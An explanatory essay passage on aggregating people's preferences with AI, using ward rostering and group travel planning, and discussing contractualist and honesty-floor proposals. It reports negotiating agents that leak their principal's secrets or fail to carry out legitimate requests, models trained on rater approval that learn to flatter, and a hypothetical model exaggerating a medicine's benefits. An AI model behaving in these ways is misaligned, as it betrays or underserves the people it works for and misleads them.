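A fairness score of 54.2 doesn't prove that the agent neglected anyone. The score is the worst-off traveller's points as a percentage of the best-off traveller's. Like the Gini coefficient, it can be higher for a plan that is worse for everyone. A plan worth 5 points to each of two people scores 100, while a plan worth 6 to the first and 10 to the second scores 60. We also don't know how high a score was possible on trips where people wanted incompatible things.

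The last column is more worrying, because no model produced a workable plan more than 12% of the time. A workable plan had to pass nine checks on matters such as transport, lodging and timing. The fairness scores therefore mostly describe trips that nobody could take as planned. Cheng and colleagues allowed only one final plan, whereas real travellers could point out a missing train and ask for another version.

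As in scheduling, a language model could ask people what they want and leave the planning to a solver. Cheng and colleagues report that methods of this kind have reached pass rates above 97% on an earlier benchmark for single travellers. A solver would guarantee that the trains connect, but the group would still have to choose between the highest total satisfaction and the best result for the worst-off traveller.

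A ward could instead give every nurse her own agent to negotiate swaps for her. Each agent would have to be loyal to one person while talking to another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in this position. One example is an agent selling a used car for someone who would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know.

Nine models harmed their own side in at most 19.5% of cases, and three did so in more than half. Those three leaked secrets in only 3% of cases, compared with 12% for the nine, but they failed to carry out a legitimate request in 67% of cases, compared with 14%. Li and Shi tried detailed instructions and extra training, but each reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other.

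If each nurse had a personal agent, nobody would have to choose weights for the whole ward. But the result would depend on how well each agent bargained and what each nurse had to offer. A nurse who can work only mornings has few shifts to trade, however badly she needs Saturday off. A shared agent could take her need into account if the ward had agreed that need should count.

### Should AI follow preferences at all?

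Some critics think that combining preferences is the wrong goal, however well it is done. One version of this objection draws on contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that rules are justified if the people who live under them could agree to them. According to *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment should mean following standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated, rather than matching preferences.

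On a ward, a contractualist would ask what rule about weddings and missed weekends Ana and Ruth could both accept before knowing which of them would need it, rather than add up how much each wants the Saturday. Wards already work partly this way. Employers and staff negotiate rest periods, and the software then satisfies as many preferences as it can within them.

Kazeev and Phan reply that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards. Negotiation doesn't avoid aggregation either, because somebody has to decide who takes part, how many seats each group gets and what happens if the talks fail. The last decision matters because whoever does well without an agreement can hold out for better terms. A company that can release its model anyway has much less reason to give way than the people the model will affect.

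A contractualist can answer that negotiators have to offer reasons that others might accept, which preference scores don't require. Uhde and colleagues found that some nurses want such reasons too.

Kazeev and Phan make a different objection, which is that some standards shouldn't be open to negotiation. They argue as follows:

1. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but as raters they tend to reward answers that agree with them or sound confident.
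2. A model trained on their approval therefore learns to flatter and to sound right.
3. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should instead be fixed constraints, which developers test against something other than approval, such as how well a model's forecasts turn out.
4. Within those constraints, the model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem. It can still adapt to local conventions and to people's legitimate choices between values.

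Honesty should be a hard constraint on an AI system, not one more item in a weighted sum. A model trained to improve patients' health might discover that exaggerating a medicine's benefits makes people more likely to take it. If honesty had only a weight, a large enough health benefit would outweigh it, whereas a hard constraint rules out the lie whatever the benefit. Wards have a similar reason to make minimum rest a hard constraint.

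The floor depends partly on preferences, because Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people want from AI when they think about it carefully. Their evidence that raters reward flattery is a good reason to distrust quick comparisons, but not to stop asking people what they want. In the 75-country survey, truthfulness was the most common wish.

Someone also has to decide how strict the floor should be. Kazeev and Phan would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they admit that the line partly reflects what users will tolerate. The constraints can also conflict. European law can require search engines to omit certain results about a person, which is misleadingly incomplete under Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty. They would accept the omission if the company disclosed it. If a government requires a model to state a falsehood, they see no way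 to satisfy every constraint, and the developer must comply or leave the market.

A floor also leaves most everyday conflicts unresolved. An accurate, honest and lawful planner still has to choose between Ana and Ruth, and the city still has to decide about its streets. Kazeev and Phan accept this and leave legitimate trade-offs between values open. Their proposal changes which answers a company may choose from, but the company still needs a way to choose among them.

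A third objection is that preferences aren't stable enough to serve as a target. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options. People also judge a treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Technology can also change what people want, so a system that aims to satisfy its users could succeed by giving them wishes that are easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should control how AI influences people's preferences over time.

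That would require someone to decide which influences are acceptable, and a model that tries to improve people's preferences could easily become paternalistic. The revised Model Spec is cautious. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. This protects her from being overruled, but not from slower changes to her preferences that she never notices. Scheduling offers little guidance on that problem, because a ward can ask for new requests every month, and rostering software has no obvious way to make Ana care less about her friend's wedding.
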